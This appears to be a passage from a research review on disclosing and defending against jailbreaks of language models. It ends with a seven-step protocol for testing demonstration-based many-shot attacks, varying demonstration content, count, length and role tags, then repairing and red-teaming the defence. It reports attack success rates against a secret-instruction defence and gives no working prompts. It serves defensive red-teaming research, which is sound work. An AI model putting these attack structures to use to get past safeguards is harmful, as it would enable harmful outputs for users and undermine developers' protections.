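How long the discoverer of an attack should wait before publishing it depends on how long the repair takes. A company that can update a classifier in a day needs only a short delay, while retraining the main model takes longer. The problem is never fully fixed in open-weight models, because people can keep using copies they have already downloaded. The discoverer can still agree a deadline with the developer and publish an explanation of the weakness without a working prompt.

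Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer could cause serious damage, because the defence improves only after an attack has succeeded. If a new jailbreak gets a model to help with weapons, the company may have to block a wider range of requests until the repair is ready, and outside researchers have a stronger reason to wait.

Publishing a new attack helps defenders as well as attackers. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their methods would have been more dangerous, because developers would have kept using defences that only appeared to work. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for new jailbreak research every week or month and adds a summary of each attack to the material it uses to recognise them.

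A paper that describes an attack but releases no test data is less useful to defenders. Ming and colleagues say that most research on new attacks has this problem, and they released nine test sets covering six threats. Kim and colleagues promised to share their code and findings with verified researchers under access controls. Controlled access seems better while an attack still works, because other groups can check the result without the prompts becoming public. The case for releasing the test set is stronger once the main developers have fixed their systems.

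Details of the defence should usually be public. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested relies on an instruction that the attacker is not supposed to know. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. Secrecy helped a little but did not make the defence strong, and it would have prevented other researchers from finding the weakness. Companies can still keep passwords, keys and exact thresholds secret.

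### A protocol for the next attack

A research team could use the following steps for a new attack based on demonstrations.

1. Reproduce it. Choose at least 200 harmful requests that the model refuses when asked directly, and test each one with and without the attack. If an attack fails on all of 50 requests, its true success rate could still be about 6%; with 200 requests, the figure is about 1.5%. Shuffling the demonstrations and repeating the test is useful, but it doesn't replace a larger set of requests. People should read a sample of the answers to check the automated judge.

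2. Vary one factor at a time. The table gives a minimum set of comparisons.

| Factor | Versions to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Harmful answers, harmless answers, refusals, filler | Length and opening instruction |
| Number of demonstrations | 16, 64, 256 | Total tokens |
| Length | 2,000 tokens up to the full context window | Number of demonstrations |
| Opening instruction | Ordinary, malicious | Everything after it |
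| Role tags | Real, imitated, none | The words of the dialogue |

Researchers should then test the most important factors in combination. Kim and colleagues tested harmless text only with a malicious instruction, so their results cannot establish how much of the effect requires both. The tests should include some newly written demonstrations. Kim and colleagues suspect that their public examples may have worked differently from the new ones in Anthropic's study, so a test with public examples alone could underestimate the attack.

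3. Fit the slope and intercept of the negative log-likelihood on shorter prompts, and check whether the curve predicts the results on longer ones. Judge actual answers at the same lengths. In Kim and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily as demonstrations were added, while the attack success rate stayed near zero at most lengths.

4. Repair the system. A classifier trained on variants of the attack can provide quick protection while the developer works on the main model. Its training data should include harmless prompts in the same format. After any change to the main model, fit the curve again to see whether the slope has changed or only the intercept.

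5. Attack the repaired system. Start with variants that the people who built the repair have never seen. Then give a separate team a full description of the defence, a fixed budget and permission to use both automated search and human testers. The team should spend the same budget on the undefended system, so that the comparison shows how much harder the repair has made the attack.

6. Measure what ordinary users lose. Alongside the standard over-refusal tests, run the prompts that a repair is most likely to damage, such as fifty customer messages with topic labels, the forum moderators' examples and long harmless conversations. Compare accuracy with and without the repair as the number of demonstrations grows. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Chen, Wei and colleagues ran tests of this kind, although both defences act on the prompt.

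7. Repeat the tests on the next model, and whenever the developer lengthens the context window. Hadeliya and colleagues found that the same padding made one model refuse more often and another less often, so a result on one model is weak evidence about its successor. Keep some of the test prompts private, because a developer may train on the published ones, and a new model could then pass by recognising them.
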